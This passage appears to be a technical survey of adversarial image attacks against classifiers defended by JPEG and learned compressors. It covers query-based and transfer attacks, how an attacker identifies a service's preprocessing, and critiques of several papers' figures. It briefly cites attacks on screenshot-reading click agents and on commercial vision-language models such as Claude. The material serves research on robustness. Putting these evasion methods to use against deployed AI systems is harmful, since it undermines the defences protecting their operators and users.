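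These figures depend on tuning. The setting that mattered most for HopSkipJump was γ, which controls the length of its probes in the software that Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini used. At the default of 10, the untargeted distances for JPEG at quality 60 were 29.2 for the unaware attack and 22.2 for the aware one, so knowing the compression would alone have reduced the distance by only a quarter. Both attacks did best at γ = 100,000, which makes each probe about two-thirds as long as the current distance to the original. Probes that long can cross JPEG's rounding thresholds.

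Even the 8-bit rounding of an ordinary image file hindered the untuned attack, which reached a distance of 29.1, compared with 5.0 after tuning. The reported distances use the best of about five settings for each attack, and a real attacker would have to use queries on a few pictures to find the best setting.

An attacker also needs queries to exploit this knowledge. For targeted QEBA on JPEG, the aware attack's distance was only 1.1 times smaller than the unaware attack's after 500 queries, but 2.5 times smaller beyond 10,000. By then both attacks had nearly stopped improving, and the unaware one did not get as close as the aware one at any query budget up to 50,000. A strict query limit might therefore remove most of the attacker's benefit against JPEG. It wouldn't against resizing, where the aware attack's distance was about 4.5 times smaller at every query budget.

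Tests of compression as a defence still often use an attacker who is unaware of the compression. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that read a screenshot and choose where to click. JPEG at quality 75 reduced the success rate of its untargeted attack from 75.07% to below 21% on one model and from 72.93% to below 17% on another. The paper rightly warns that these results don't establish robustness to an attack that takes JPEG into account.

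### Learned compressors keep some of their effect

*Preprocessors Matter!* claims in its abstract that aware attacks "recover the same efficacy as when attacking the model alone". The claim is true for JPEG but too strong for learned compressors. The next table gives untargeted HopSkipJump distances at two compression strengths, which for JPEG are quality 80 (milder) and quality 60 (stronger).

| Compressor | Milder, unaware | Milder, aware | Stronger, unaware | Stronger, aware |
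|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 8.9 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Hyperprior | 25.1 | 15.8 | 28.7 | 14.0 |
| Factorized | 24.0 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 11.7 |
| Attention | 25.7 | 14.3 | 31.3 | 13.4 |
| Anchor | 27.3 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 6.6 |

In every row, stronger compression makes the unaware attack less effective and the aware attack more effective. A designer who tested only the unaware attack would conclude that more compression gives more protection, even though it gives less against an attacker who knows the compressor.

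No aware attack on a learned compressor got as low as the bare classifier's 3.6. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the learned compressors needed 256 by 256 pixel images and the other tests used 224 by 224, but converting them to a typical change per pixel value allows for the difference. For the milder Hyperprior, the aware attack's 15.8 becomes 9.1 levels, compared with 2.4 for the bare classifier, so the ratio is still nearly four. For Anchor, the ratio is less than two.

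The results for Attention at the milder setting are inconsistent. One of the paper's tables gives 33.8 for the unaware attack, 14.3 for SNS and 12.6 for Biased-Gradient. Another gives 25.7, 12.6 and 14.3 for what should be the same test. The SNS and Biased-Gradient figures appear to have been swapped in one of the tables, so it is unclear which aware attack was better on this compressor. In both tables, the distances for the aware attacks are still between three and a half and four times that of the bare classifier.

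The remaining distance is an upper limit on the distance an attacker needs, and a better attack might lower it. The Biased-Gradient Attack needs useful gradients from the compressor, and Räber and colleagues found that Hyperprior masks its gradients. The recovery phase also made only three attempts at choosing λ for neural compressors, compared with ten for JPEG, because each attempt takes a lot of computation. And unlike a resizer, a learned compressor changes a picture again when applied a second time, which breaks an assumption behind the attack. So learned compressors were harder for this attack with 5,000 queries, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder they would be for a stronger attack.

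### Several steps in a row

Deployed services usually resize and crop pictures as well as compressing them. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini tested three such pipelines with targeted QEBA, treating each as a single preprocessor:

| Steps before the classifier | Unaware | SNS | Biased-Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, 8-bit rounding | 122.4 | 144.9 | 97.9 |
| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 283.1 | 237.5 | 153.7 |
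| Resize 512 to 224, 6-bit rounding | 89.8 | 90.9 | 49.0 |

The attacker's knowledge reduced the distance by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, less than the 2.5 for JPEG alone. The full-size pictures have about 21 times as many pixels as the classifier's input in the first two rows, so their distances look larger than they are. Even so, a distance of 153.7 means a typical change of 22 levels per value, which people would notice. A long pipeline ending in JPEG was much harder to attack than JPEG alone, at least for this attack and query budget.

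### Finding out which compressor is in use

The attacker can often learn the preprocessor from labels alone, by guessing and checking. The method of Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini starts with two almost identical pictures that the service labels differently. They are so close to the boundary between the two labels that most further changes would give them the same label. For each candidate compressor, the attacker alters both pictures in ways that it would erase completely. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before, so neither label changes. If it is wrong, some of the alteration gets through and at least one label will probably change.

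They tested this on classifiers from Hugging Face, a model-hosting site that lists the preprocessing for most of its models, which let them check the answers. Each experiment used ten randomly chosen models. Identifying a JPEG quality setting between 50 and 100 took 70 queries on average, and identifying a centre crop took 52. Identifying an arbitrary resize to between 200 and 800 pixels took 632 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 543, but 49 if the attacker considered only common sizes.

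A service's preprocessing rarely changes, so the attacker makes these seventy queries once and reuses the result for every picture. Seventy is 1.4% of the 5,000 queries that the attacks above used on each picture. Keeping the JPEG quality setting secret therefore gives almost no protection.

An attacker can only test compressors they can run, so their candidates won't include a learned compressor that the operator trained and whose weights were never released.

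*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) recovers preprocessing details from the text answers of vision-language models, including commercial ones such as versions of GPT and Claude. The researchers asked the models to count the cells in coloured grids. The models failed at regularly spaced cell sizes, and the spacing revealed how each system resized pictures and divided them into patches. Hu and colleagues report that this knowledge improves transfer attacks. They looked for resizing and padding but did not try to identify a compressor.

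An attacker who can't identify the preprocessing can prepare for several possibilities at once. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access to a face recognition network but not to the steps before it. Using one face detector for the attack and another in the target system reduced success from 100% to 22% in the worst case, because the two cropped the face differently. The method of resizing made little difference. Averaging the attack over several detectors and resizing methods raised success by up to 27%. Not knowing the preprocessing therefore lowers success substantially when a wrong guess greatly changes the classifier's input, but the attacker can recover part of that loss without any queries.

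### Why JPEG became easier to attack than nothing

Rounding lets an aware attacker make a small change that becomes a larger one after compression. Suppose the quantisation step is 10 and the search has raised a coefficient from 34 to 41, which JPEG restores as 40. The recovery phase can lower the coefficient to just above 35 and JPEG will still restore it as 40, so a change of about 1 has the same effect as a change of 7. If the search raised another coefficient from 30 to 33, JPEG restores it as 30, so the recovery phase can undo that change without altering the restored value.

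A simplified example shows how much this could matter. It has 100 coefficients that are equally important to the classifier, and their restored values have to rise by 100 in total to cause a mistake. Without compression, the smallest change that achieves this raises each coefficient by 1, for an l2 distance of 10. With a quantisation step of 10, only ten coefficients have to cross a threshold. If the coefficients are evenly spread between thresholds, the nearest ten lie 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 below a threshold. Moving them across takes an l2 distance of √(0.1² + 0.2² + … + 1.0²), or about 2. With a step of 20, only five have to cross, and the distance falls to about 1.5.

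Most coefficients for fine ripples, however, are close to zero, midway between thresholds, so moving ten of them across would take a distance of √(10 × 5²), or about 16. An attacker who spreads noise over everything has to make these large changes, while one who knows the quality setting can compute where each coefficient lies and choose those that need only a small change to cross. This fits the drop in the aware distance as JPEG became stronger, from 2.8 at quality 100 to 2.3 at 80 and 1.5 at 60.

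Mistakes caused by JPEG alone could also lower the average, if the test assigned a distance of zero to pictures that were misclassified before the attack. But 58% of the pictures would have to be misclassified this way to bring the average from 3.6 down to 1.5, and JPEG at quality 60 causes far fewer mistakes than that.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They argue that compression shrinks the region around a picture in which the classifier gives the right answer, so the picture is closer to the region's border before the attack begins. They took 100 correctly classified pictures and tested a 61 by 61 grid of altered versions of each, with and without JPEG. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier got fewer of the altered versions right, and its average margin (the true class's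 score minus the highest other score) also fell.

Their attacks, however, use a different threat model. The attacker compresses the picture, then uses the classifier's gradients to perturb it. The perturbed picture goes to the classifier with no further rounding, so the attacker has no thresholds to overcome or exploit. The perturbation budget is also measured from the compressed picture, so JPEG's changes don't count towards it.

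The evidence is weak even in that setting. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Evans and colleagues report in their text 23.4% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 8.5% when JPEG comes first. Their results table gives 10.03% and 8.46%, a much smaller gap. In the same table, accuracy under PGD rises from 0.01% without JPEG to 4.73% with it. They say they used identical budgets, but their list of default settings gives the fast gradient sign method a budget of 0.01 on its own and 0.02 after JPEG.

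The paper's mathematical argument also has a gap. It assumes that a small change to the input causes a proportionately small change in the compressor's output, which is false at a rounding threshold. It then shows that a perturbation below a certain size cannot cause a mistake, and that this safe size shrinks as the margin shrinks. The paper presents the safe size as the largest perturbation the classifier can withstand, but the proof doesn't rule out that it can withstand larger ones.

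Evans and colleagues also reversed the order and applied JPEG after the attack, as a compression defence does. Accuracy rose from 23.38% to 45.86%, and they conclude that compression after an attack can move a picture back towards the right class. But the attack was not designed to account for compression. When Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini used the same order with an attacker who knew about JPEG, compression made the attack easier.

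A smaller margin may still contribute, since JPEG discards detail that the classifier uses. But if it were the main cause, the four learned compressors should also have made the classifier easier to attack than no compressor, and none did. Rounding thresholds explain the difference better. An attacker can easily compute JPEG's thresholds for each coefficient, but has to use gradients to search through a neural network for those of a learned compressor.

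## Do adversarial images made on another model survive compression?

Adversarial images made on another model often survive compression. Mahmood and colleagues made adversarial images on an ordinary substitute model using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and tested them on two classifiers defended by compression. The defended classifiers got 36% and 39% of the images right, compared with 38% for the undefended one. Compression removes many small, finely patterned perturbations, but compressing heavily enough to remove the rest reduces accuracy on clean images.

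### Why a perturbation made on one network fools another

A transfer attack works if the substitute and the target agree, even slightly, on which changes are harmful. If δ is a small perturbation and G is the gradient of the target's loss, then

change in the target's loss ≈ G · δ = ‖G‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between G and δ. The attacker can't compute G, so they point δ along the gradient of the substitute, and cos θ then measures how well the two gradients agree.

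The agreement doesn't have to be good. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. A substitute whose gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's would raise the target's loss about 19 times as much as random noise of the same size. (P-RGF relies on the same agreement to choose its queries.)

The usual explanation for the agreement is that networks trained on similar pictures rely on the same faint patterns, which predict the class but mean nothing to a person. Networks with similar designs agree more. *Latent Danger Zone* reports that, in tests at 16/255 without compression, an attack called L2T run on the convolutional network VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 99% of pictures. It fooled DeiT-B, a transformer that processes a picture as a set of patches, on 55%.

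The attacker never differentiates the target, so JPEG's zero gradient doesn't stop them. In the pure form of the attack they don't query the target either, so a query limit doesn't help. But compression can still alter the adversarial image. If g is the compressor, x the original image and δ the perturbation, the classifier receives a change of g(x + δ) − g(x) instead of δ. The perturbation therefore has to work on the target and survive the compressor's rounding.

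### Three ways to build the substitute

In the simplest attack, the attacker trains or downloads an ordinary classifier and makes adversarial images against it. Mahmood and colleagues call this a pure black-box attack. The attacker can then submit the same images to any target, defended or not.

An attacker who knows or guesses the compressor can put it in front of the substitute model and run BPDA or a smooth version of JPEG locally, so that the search favours changes that survive rounding. Shin and Song's attacks were far more successful when they accounted for compression, but those attacks used the target's own weights, so the results show survival under compression without any loss from moving between models.

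The remaining attacker doesn't need to know the compressor, because they train the substitute on labels from the defended system. Mahmood and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Submit some of the original training pictures to the defended system and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a substitute on those labels.
3. Make a new version of every picture by moving each value by 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the recorded label.
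4. Get labels for the new pictures, add them to the collection and train again.

The collection of training pictures doubles between rounds. With four rounds of training and 50,000 pictures at the start, the attacker needs labels for 400,000 pictures. The same number of queries would allow only 80 label-only attacks at 5,000 queries each, whereas a trained substitute model can be used to attack any number of pictures without further queries.

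A substitute trained this way is an ordinary smooth network, so it has useful gradients, unlike the real pipeline. It is less clear how much the substitute learns about the compressor, because a mild compressor changes the labels of few clean pictures. The altered pictures from step 3 probably reveal more about the compressor.

### When rounding erases the perturbation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, worked out when rounding is certain to remove a perturbation. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no coefficient of an 8 by 8 block can change by more than 8ε. Suppose the clean coefficient is already a multiple of the quantisation step. Rounding then restores it exactly as long as the change is less than half a step, so the perturbation is sure to disappear if

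quantisation step > 16 × ε

Every step would have to exceed 64 for a budget of four levels, but the brightness steps of JPEG at quality 75 only run from 5 to 61.

The clean coefficient's distance from a threshold matters as much as the size of the step, because a coefficient just below a threshold can cross it after a tiny change. Liu and colleagues therefore propose compressing each picture twice with the same table, once in the camera, before an attacker can alter it, and once just before classification. The first compression moves every coefficient to a multiple of its step, as far from the thresholds as possible. This protection is fragile, because resizing the picture between the two compressions, or cropping it by a few pixels, moves the coefficients away from those multiples.

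Compression works well against most perturbations because they are far from the worst case. If each value moves by four levels with a random sign, a coefficient typically moves by about 4. With a step of 30, a coefficient that starts on a multiple of the step has to move by 15 to be rounded differently, and fewer than one in 5,000 move that far. The share rounded differently rises to about one in 80 with a step of 20, and to more than half with a step of 5.

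Liu and colleagues found that perturbations from the fast gradient sign method are spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies. Standard JPEG uses small quantization steps for coarse patterns, so it leaves the coarse part of the perturbation in place. In their test on MobileNet, a small classifier, JPEG at quality 50 still let the attack succeed 62% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 8 percentage points.

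Their table for ImageNet uses a step of 20 for the coefficients that vary most among natural pictures, which are probably the most useful to a classifier, and 30 for the others. They report that this raised accuracy on adversarial pictures from about 20% to about 90% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than one point. Against BPDA, accuracy was about 60%. So a well-chosen table can remove most perturbations if the attacker doesn't expect it, even when the attacker makes the pictures using the target's own classifier.

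### Nine defences against trained substitutes

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences against transfer attacks, including Feature Distillation and ComDefend. ComDefend compresses 24-bit pixels to 12 bits with one neural network and reconstructs them with another. The tests used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (28 by 28 grey pictures of clothes), with perturbation budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 in the l-infinity norm, or about 13 and 26 levels on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The undefended classifiers were a ResNet-56 and a VGG-16. The substitute model, on which the adversarial images were made, was always a much smaller convolutional network.

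They made the adversarial pictures with six gradient attacks on the substitute, in targeted and untargeted versions. The untargeted momentum attack, described below, was the strongest on the undefended classifiers. To measure each defence, they subtracted the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack from the defended one's:

improvement = defended accuracy − undefended accuracy

The next table shows the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker had all the training pictures and labels from the target. Under this attack, the undefended classifiers had an accuracy of 25.9% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The "clean" columns show the change in accuracy without an attack.

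| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Clean | Fashion-MNIST | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComDefend | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Feature Distillation | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
| BaRT, four random transformations | +18.4 | −17.7 | +27.3 | −10.6 |
| Buffer Zones, eight networks that must agree | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| The Odds are Odd, a statistical test for attacks | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
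| Ensemble trained for diversity | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Error-correcting output codes | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| Distribution classifier over random resizes | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| k-Winner-Take-All activations | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

Mahmood and colleagues call an accuracy improvement below 25 percentage points marginal, and on each dataset seven of the nine defences stayed below that threshold against every attack. The threshold is arbitrary, and Feature Distillation fell below it on CIFAR-10 even though its 13.8-point gain raised accuracy by more than half, from 25.9% to 39.7%. Against PGD, a weaker attack in these tests, Feature Distillation gained 19.4 points.

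The loss of clean accuracy cancels most of that gain. The tests with labels from the target seem to have used only pictures that each classifier got right before the attack, since Feature Distillation scored about 97% under the weakest attacks but got only 71.3% of clean pictures right. If the pictures it misclassified before the attack are included, its accuracy under the momentum attack would be about 28% (39.7% of 71.3%), compared with 24% for the undefended classifier. The gain is then about 4 points, while accuracy on clean pictures falls by 21.5 points.

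The tests with an ordinary substitute seem to have counted all pictures, including those misclassified when clean, which explains the small differences at the start of this section. Under the momentum attack, Feature Distillation still classified about 55% of the pictures it got right when clean, compared with 41% for the undefended classifier. It removed some perturbations but caused about as many mistakes as it prevented. ComDefend also kept about 41% of its correct classifications, so it removed almost none of this attack's perturbations.

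### How much the attacker's data matters

Mahmood and colleagues also varied the share of the original training pictures available to the attacker, from 1% to 100%. The figures below are for the untargeted momentum attack with labels from the target model. "CD" is ComDefend and "FD" is Feature Distillation.

| Share of data | CIFAR-10, undefended | CD | FD | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | CD | FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
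| 1% | 79.3% | +10.9 | −3.6 | 47.5% | +12.3 | −15.0 |
| 25% | 59.7% | +7.8 | −14.6 | 13.5% | +8.9 | −6.6 |
| 50% | 42.6% | −6.7 | −1.0 | 10.7% | +8.0 | −2.0 |
| 75% | 39.2% | −6.3 | +0.7 | 11.4% | +7.6 | −3.9 |
| 100% | 25.9% | +8.4 | +13.8 | 11.1% | +7.4 | −4.3 |

The amount of data the attacker had affected accuracy far more than the compressor did. On Fashion-MNIST, giving the attacker 15,000 pictures instead of 600 reduced undefended accuracy by 34 points, while ComDefend added 8.84 points on average over the five attackers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with ComDefend was sometimes slightly above and sometimes slightly below that of the undefended classifier.

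Some of that movement is probably noise. ComDefend's result on CIFAR-10 goes from −6.3 to +8.4 when the attacker's share rises from 75% to 100%. With 1,000 test pictures, the random choice of pictures would explain a swing of about 6 points at most, so the rest probably comes from differences between trained substitutes. Feature Distillation's 13.8 points are also an exception, since eight of its other nine results are negative and the ninth is +0.7. Training several substitutes for each setting would have shown how reliable that figure is.

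Mahmood and colleagues suggest that ComDefend helps a little because its two networks act as extra layers, and deeper models are somewhat harder to attack by transfer. If so, a deeper classifier with no compressor might do as well, but they leave that question open.

### What the target's labels add

In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, Mahmood and colleagues gave two attackers all the training pictures and the same kind of substitute model, but only one attacker had labels from the target model. Those labels raised the success rate by at least 20 percentage points against seven of the nine defences, including both compression defences. Mahmood and colleagues take this as proof that the attack using the target's labels adapts to the defence.

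Their tables don't quite support that reading. Under the momentum attack, ComDefend's accuracy fell from 41.1% to 18.5% and Feature Distillation's from 36.2% to 6.8%. But accuracy also fell from 35.1% to 11.1% on the undefended classifier, which had no defence to adapt to. The attacker who queries the target also trains on up to eight times as many pictures, and most of the benefit probably comes from those extra pictures and from imitating the classifier more closely. Testing what the substitute learned about compression would require attacking the compressed target with another substitute, trained on the same number of labels from the uncompressed classifier.

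### Why the study left out query attacks

Mahmood and colleagues didn't test attacks that only query the target. They argued that gradient masking can neutralise score-based attacks, that label-only attacks may do badly against randomised models, and that a little Gaussian noise on the input may be enough to deter both.

These are good reasons to doubt query attacks on BaRT, but they don't apply to Feature Distillation, which always gives the same output for the same picture. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded against Feature Distillation on 99.5% of pictures. A defence that did well in the transfer tests could therefore still fail against query attacks, and the study doesn't rule that out for any of the nine defences.

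### What helps a perturbation get through

Transfer attacks use several techniques to keep the perturbation from fitting the substitute too closely. Some of them also help it survive compression.

Momentum keeps a running total of the gradients from all the steps so far:

total = μ × old total + gradient ÷ (sum of the gradient's absolute values)

The attacker then raises or lowers each value according to the sign of the total. With μ = 1, earlier steps count as much as the latest one. Directions that recur across steps add up, while directions specific to the substitute model at one point tend to cancel.

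The CIFAR-10 results of Mahmood and colleagues suggest that momentum helps attacks against compression too. With labels from the target, undefended accuracy was 37.4% under PGD and 25.9% under the momentum attack, a gap of 11.5 points. The gap was 17.1 points behind Feature Distillation and 13.3 behind ComDefend. With an ordinary substitute, the gap was 7.1 points undefended, 7.5 behind Feature Distillation and 13.4 behind ComDefend. Compression widened the gap in all four cases, but in two of them the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

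Translation-invariant attacks average the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the picture. Convolutional networks respond to a shifted picture in nearly the same way, so the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly the shifted gradient. The attacker can therefore skip the copies and blur a single gradient. Blurring with a Gaussian of width s pixels multiplies a ripple with a period of P pixels by

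exp(−2π²s² ÷ P²)

A blur with a width of 3 pixels halves the strength of the coarsest ripple in a JPEG block, which has a period of 16 pixels. It leaves 6% of a ripple with a period of 8 pixels and almost nothing of one with a period of 4. The blur therefore removes the fine patterns from the gradient that JPEG would have erased, and the attack uses its perturbation budget for coarse patterns, which have small quantisation steps. Taking the sign of the blurred gradient puts some fine detail back at the edges between patches, but the patches are large.

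An attacker can also restrict the perturbation to low frequencies, as Guo, Frank and Weinberger did for query-based attacks, or steer it towards low frequencies, as the 2026 frequency-alignment attack on Claude did.

If the attacker doesn't know the quality setting, they can average the loss over several:

average loss = mean over quality settings k of F(gₖ(x + δ))

If an attacker guesses a single JPEG setting, the perturbation may fit that setting's thresholds too closely, as Shin and Song found. They avoided this by combining gradients for several settings and for the classifier without JPEG. A transfer attacker would do the same with copies of the substitute model, but the attack would then succeed less often on another network.

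### Pictures from a trained generator

*Latent Danger Zone* introduces JAD, an attack that trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on adversarial images made on VGG-16 and on a transformer. The training steers changes towards regions that both networks attend to, since other networks may attend to them too.

JAD generates candidate images and queries the target to choose among them, so it is not a pure transfer attack. But on an undefended ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.79% of pictures with a median of one query, so its success depended mostly on the candidates it generated before querying the target.

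The paper then compressed the finished pictures with JPEG. JAD still succeeded on 65.40% of them, compared with 32.70% for MCG-Attack, another method that combines substitutes with queries. CDMA, an earlier attack based on a diffusion model, was the closest alternative at 61.36%. Most of JAD's advantage over MCG-Attack may therefore come from using a diffusion model rather than from combining two kinds of network.

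The perturbation budget is also in some doubt. The paper states a limit of 16/255, but its algorithm applies the limit to the generator's internal representation of the picture rather than to the pixels. A small change there can produce a larger change in the pixels, and encoding and decoding a picture alters it even with no attack. If JAD's changes were larger than those of the other attacks, that alone could have helped them survive JPEG. The MCG-Attack figures also need caution because the paper gives exactly 32.70% for both JPEG and reduced bit depth.

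### Faces compressed to a kilobyte

Compression looks better against attackers who know nothing about the target, at least when it is severe. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, studied ways to fit a face into 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough for a barcode on an identity document. Their attackers had no access to the face recognition network, its training data or its answers. The study includes three such attacks:

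- The high-frequency attack uses no substitute at all. It weakens the picture's own fine detail and adds crafted fine noise.
- The autoencoder attack trains a small network on 3,854 pictures of 400 other people and attacks that.
- The CLIP attack uses CLIP, a general-purpose image network, as the substitute.

A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and two faces match if their lists have a high cosine similarity. Hurtik and Sochor compressed each face with and without the attack, compared both versions with the clean original, and took the difference between the two similarities as the part of the attack that survived. They averaged this difference over four networks. The table gives the results for a budget of 0.06, or about 15 levels.

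| Compressor | High-frequency | Autoencoder | CLIP | Error rate, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | 0.372 | 0.239 | – |
| JPEG, 1,024 bytes | 0.261 | 0.280 | 0.099 | 0.25% |
| JPEG, 512 bytes | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 33.4% |
| JPEG 2000, 1,024 bytes | 0.069 | 0.116 | 0.021 | 3.23% |
| JPEG 2000, 512 bytes | 0.005 | 0.014 | −0.001 | 19.5% |
| Their learned compressor, 1,024 bytes | 0.333 | 0.299 | 0.137 | 0.14% |
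| Their learned compressor, 512 bytes | 0.350 | 0.310 | 0.144 | 0.22% |

The last column is the equal error rate for one of the networks. This is the error rate when the system is set so that it accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. Guessing would give 50%.

At 1,024 bytes, JPEG removed more than half the effect of the CLIP attack but only about a quarter to a third of the effect of the other two. At 512 bytes it removed at least 85% of each attack's effect, but it also ruined so many faces that the error rate was 33.4%. Hurtik and Sochor's compressor, which they trained to preserve identity, had very low error rates but removed the least of the attacks' effect. They conclude that there is a trade-off between removing attacks and preserving identity.

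The study's measure exaggerates the benefit of heavy compression. A compressor that turned every face into the same image would score zero, the best possible result, because the attacked and clean versions would be equally unlike the original. Some of the drop at 512 bytes must come from this loss of identity. The share of attacks that still change the system's decision would be more informative, but the study doesn't report it.

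Although JPEG discards fine detail first, the high-frequency attack kept about 70% of its effect at 1,024 bytes, compared with about 40% for the CLIP attack, whose changes are spread over all frequencies. This is probably because the high-frequency attack also weakens the face's own detail, which a compressor can't restore even when it removes added noise.

Hurtik and Sochor left for future work attacks that account for the compressor. They point out that a compressor used in identity documents would be a public standard, so an attacker could put it in front of a substitute model and use BPDA to approximate gradients through the rounding.

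## Are learned compressors that produce realistic images harder to attack?

Learned compressors that produce realistic images are harder to attack with gradients than compressors of the same design trained only for low distortion. But the protection is modest, and much of it disappears when the attacker takes more steps. Nobody appears to have published a score-based or label-only attack on these compressors, so their resistance to attackers who see only outputs is unknown.

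### How a compressor learns to be realistic

A learned compressor's encoder turns the picture into an array of numbers, which the compressor rounds before the decoder rebuilds the picture. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

loss = rate + λ × distortion − β × realism

The rate is the estimated number of bits needed to store the rounded numbers. Distortion compares each picture with its reconstruction, while realism compares whole collections of pictures:

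realism = −d(distribution of reconstructions, distribution of natural pictures)

Here d measures how much two distributions differ, so realism reaches its maximum of zero when they match. The weights λ and β set how much distortion and realism count. A compression defence does not transmit the compressed file, so the rate matters only because reducing it makes the encoder discard detail.

Low distortion and high realism conflict. Suppose the encoder has discarded the fine detail in an image of gravel, and a pixel there could equally well have been 100 or 140. A decoder trained for low distortion should output 120, which gives a squared error of 400 either way. A decoder that picks 100 or 140 at random has an error of 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, or 800 on average. But its output looks more like gravel than a patch of 120s, which is a grey blur.

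Nobody can compute d exactly for photographs. HiFiC trains a second network to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and trains the compressor to produce reconstructions that this network classifies as real. Researchers usually measure realism afterwards with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the features that an image network extracts from two sets of pictures.

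In their August 2025 paper, Räber and colleagues tested more and less realistic versions of several compressors. MRIC and CRDR each have an adjustable β that lets a single network produce both more and less realistic images. Hyperprior and HiFiC are a less closely matched pair. Hyperprior was trained without a realism term, and HiFiC was trained with one. The tests also included JPEG and ELIC, but no realistic version of either.

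### Why plausible detail might help

Räber and colleagues suggest two ways realism helps. The generated detail may obscure the perturbation, and a reconstruction without blur or blocky artefacts stays close to the classifier's training images.

The results on clean pictures support the second idea. ResNet-50 correctly classified 46.02% of ImageNet pictures after CRDR compression at the lowest realism setting and 61.72% at the highest.

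The first idea is less certain, because the decoder receives only the stored numbers. If a perturbation changes none of them, the decoder produces the same picture as it would without the perturbation, whether or not it adds detail. If the perturbation changes some, the decoder adds detail that fits the changed numbers, which may favour the wrong class. In MRIC, the realism setting controls the decoder, so raising it cannot make the encoder discard more of the perturbation.

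The attacked images fit this explanation. When Räber and colleagues attacked CRDR through its gradients, the perturbations followed the image's structure and mostly affected the edges of objects. At high realism, they could also change the generated texture, but the result still looked realistic.

Filling in detail can even make a perturbation's effect worse. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied masked autoencoders, which hide some patches of a picture and reconstruct them from the rest. In their example, an adversarial picture looked almost identical to the clean one but produced a much worse reconstruction. The perturbation made the network rely on distant, dissimilar patches. A masked autoencoder isn't a compressor, but the example shows that a network trained to produce plausible detail can be sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

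### Six attacks

Räber and colleagues used the ImageNet validation images with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They ran the same five attacks as on JPEG: the unaware attack on the classifier alone, white-box PGD through the compressor, BPDA with the identity, BPDA with a trained imitation, and the distortion attack, which does not use the classifier. For compressors with an adjustable β, they added an adaptive realism attack, which uses gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting and keeps whichever setting works best.

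The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy at a budget of 4/255. JPEG's figures appeared earlier.

| Compressor | No attack | Unaware | White-box PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 51.04% | 26.68% | not tested | not tested |
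| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 59.28% | 39.00% | not tested | not tested |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

The distortion attack had little effect on high-realism CRDR, leaving accuracy at 55.67%. The adaptive realism attack was the strongest of the six against that compressor, leaving accuracy at 34.50%.

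Some of CRDR's gain from realism comes from its better accuracy on clean pictures, but the share of correct classifications that survived the strongest attack also rose, from 35% at low realism to 56% at high realism. MRIC also improved with realism, though it was tested only against the unaware attack and the attacks based on PGD through a compressor. For both compressors, accuracy under attack rose steadily with β. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate level of distortion, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much makes the object hard to recognise.

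Realism explains much less of the difference between designs. At 4/255, the strongest attacks by Räber and colleagues left accuracy at 16.43% with ELIC and 11.83% with HiFiC, although they say that JPEG and ELIC consistently do worse than the realistic compressors. On ViT, the order was the same, at 14.12% and 10.06%. Low-realism MRIC also did better than HiFiC on ResNet-50.

Comparing Hyperprior with HiFiC doesn't isolate the effect of realism either. ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures was 80.64% with no compressor, and it fell by about 2 points with Hyperprior and 19 with HiFiC. HiFiC evidently altered the pictures much more, which could explain part of its advantage under attack.

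Under the strongest attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, ViT's accuracy was 14.44% with low-realism CRDR and 27.28% with the high-realism version. At 16/255, accuracy was 2.16% and 2.46%, so realism made almost no difference.

### Why transferred perturbations mislead in both directions

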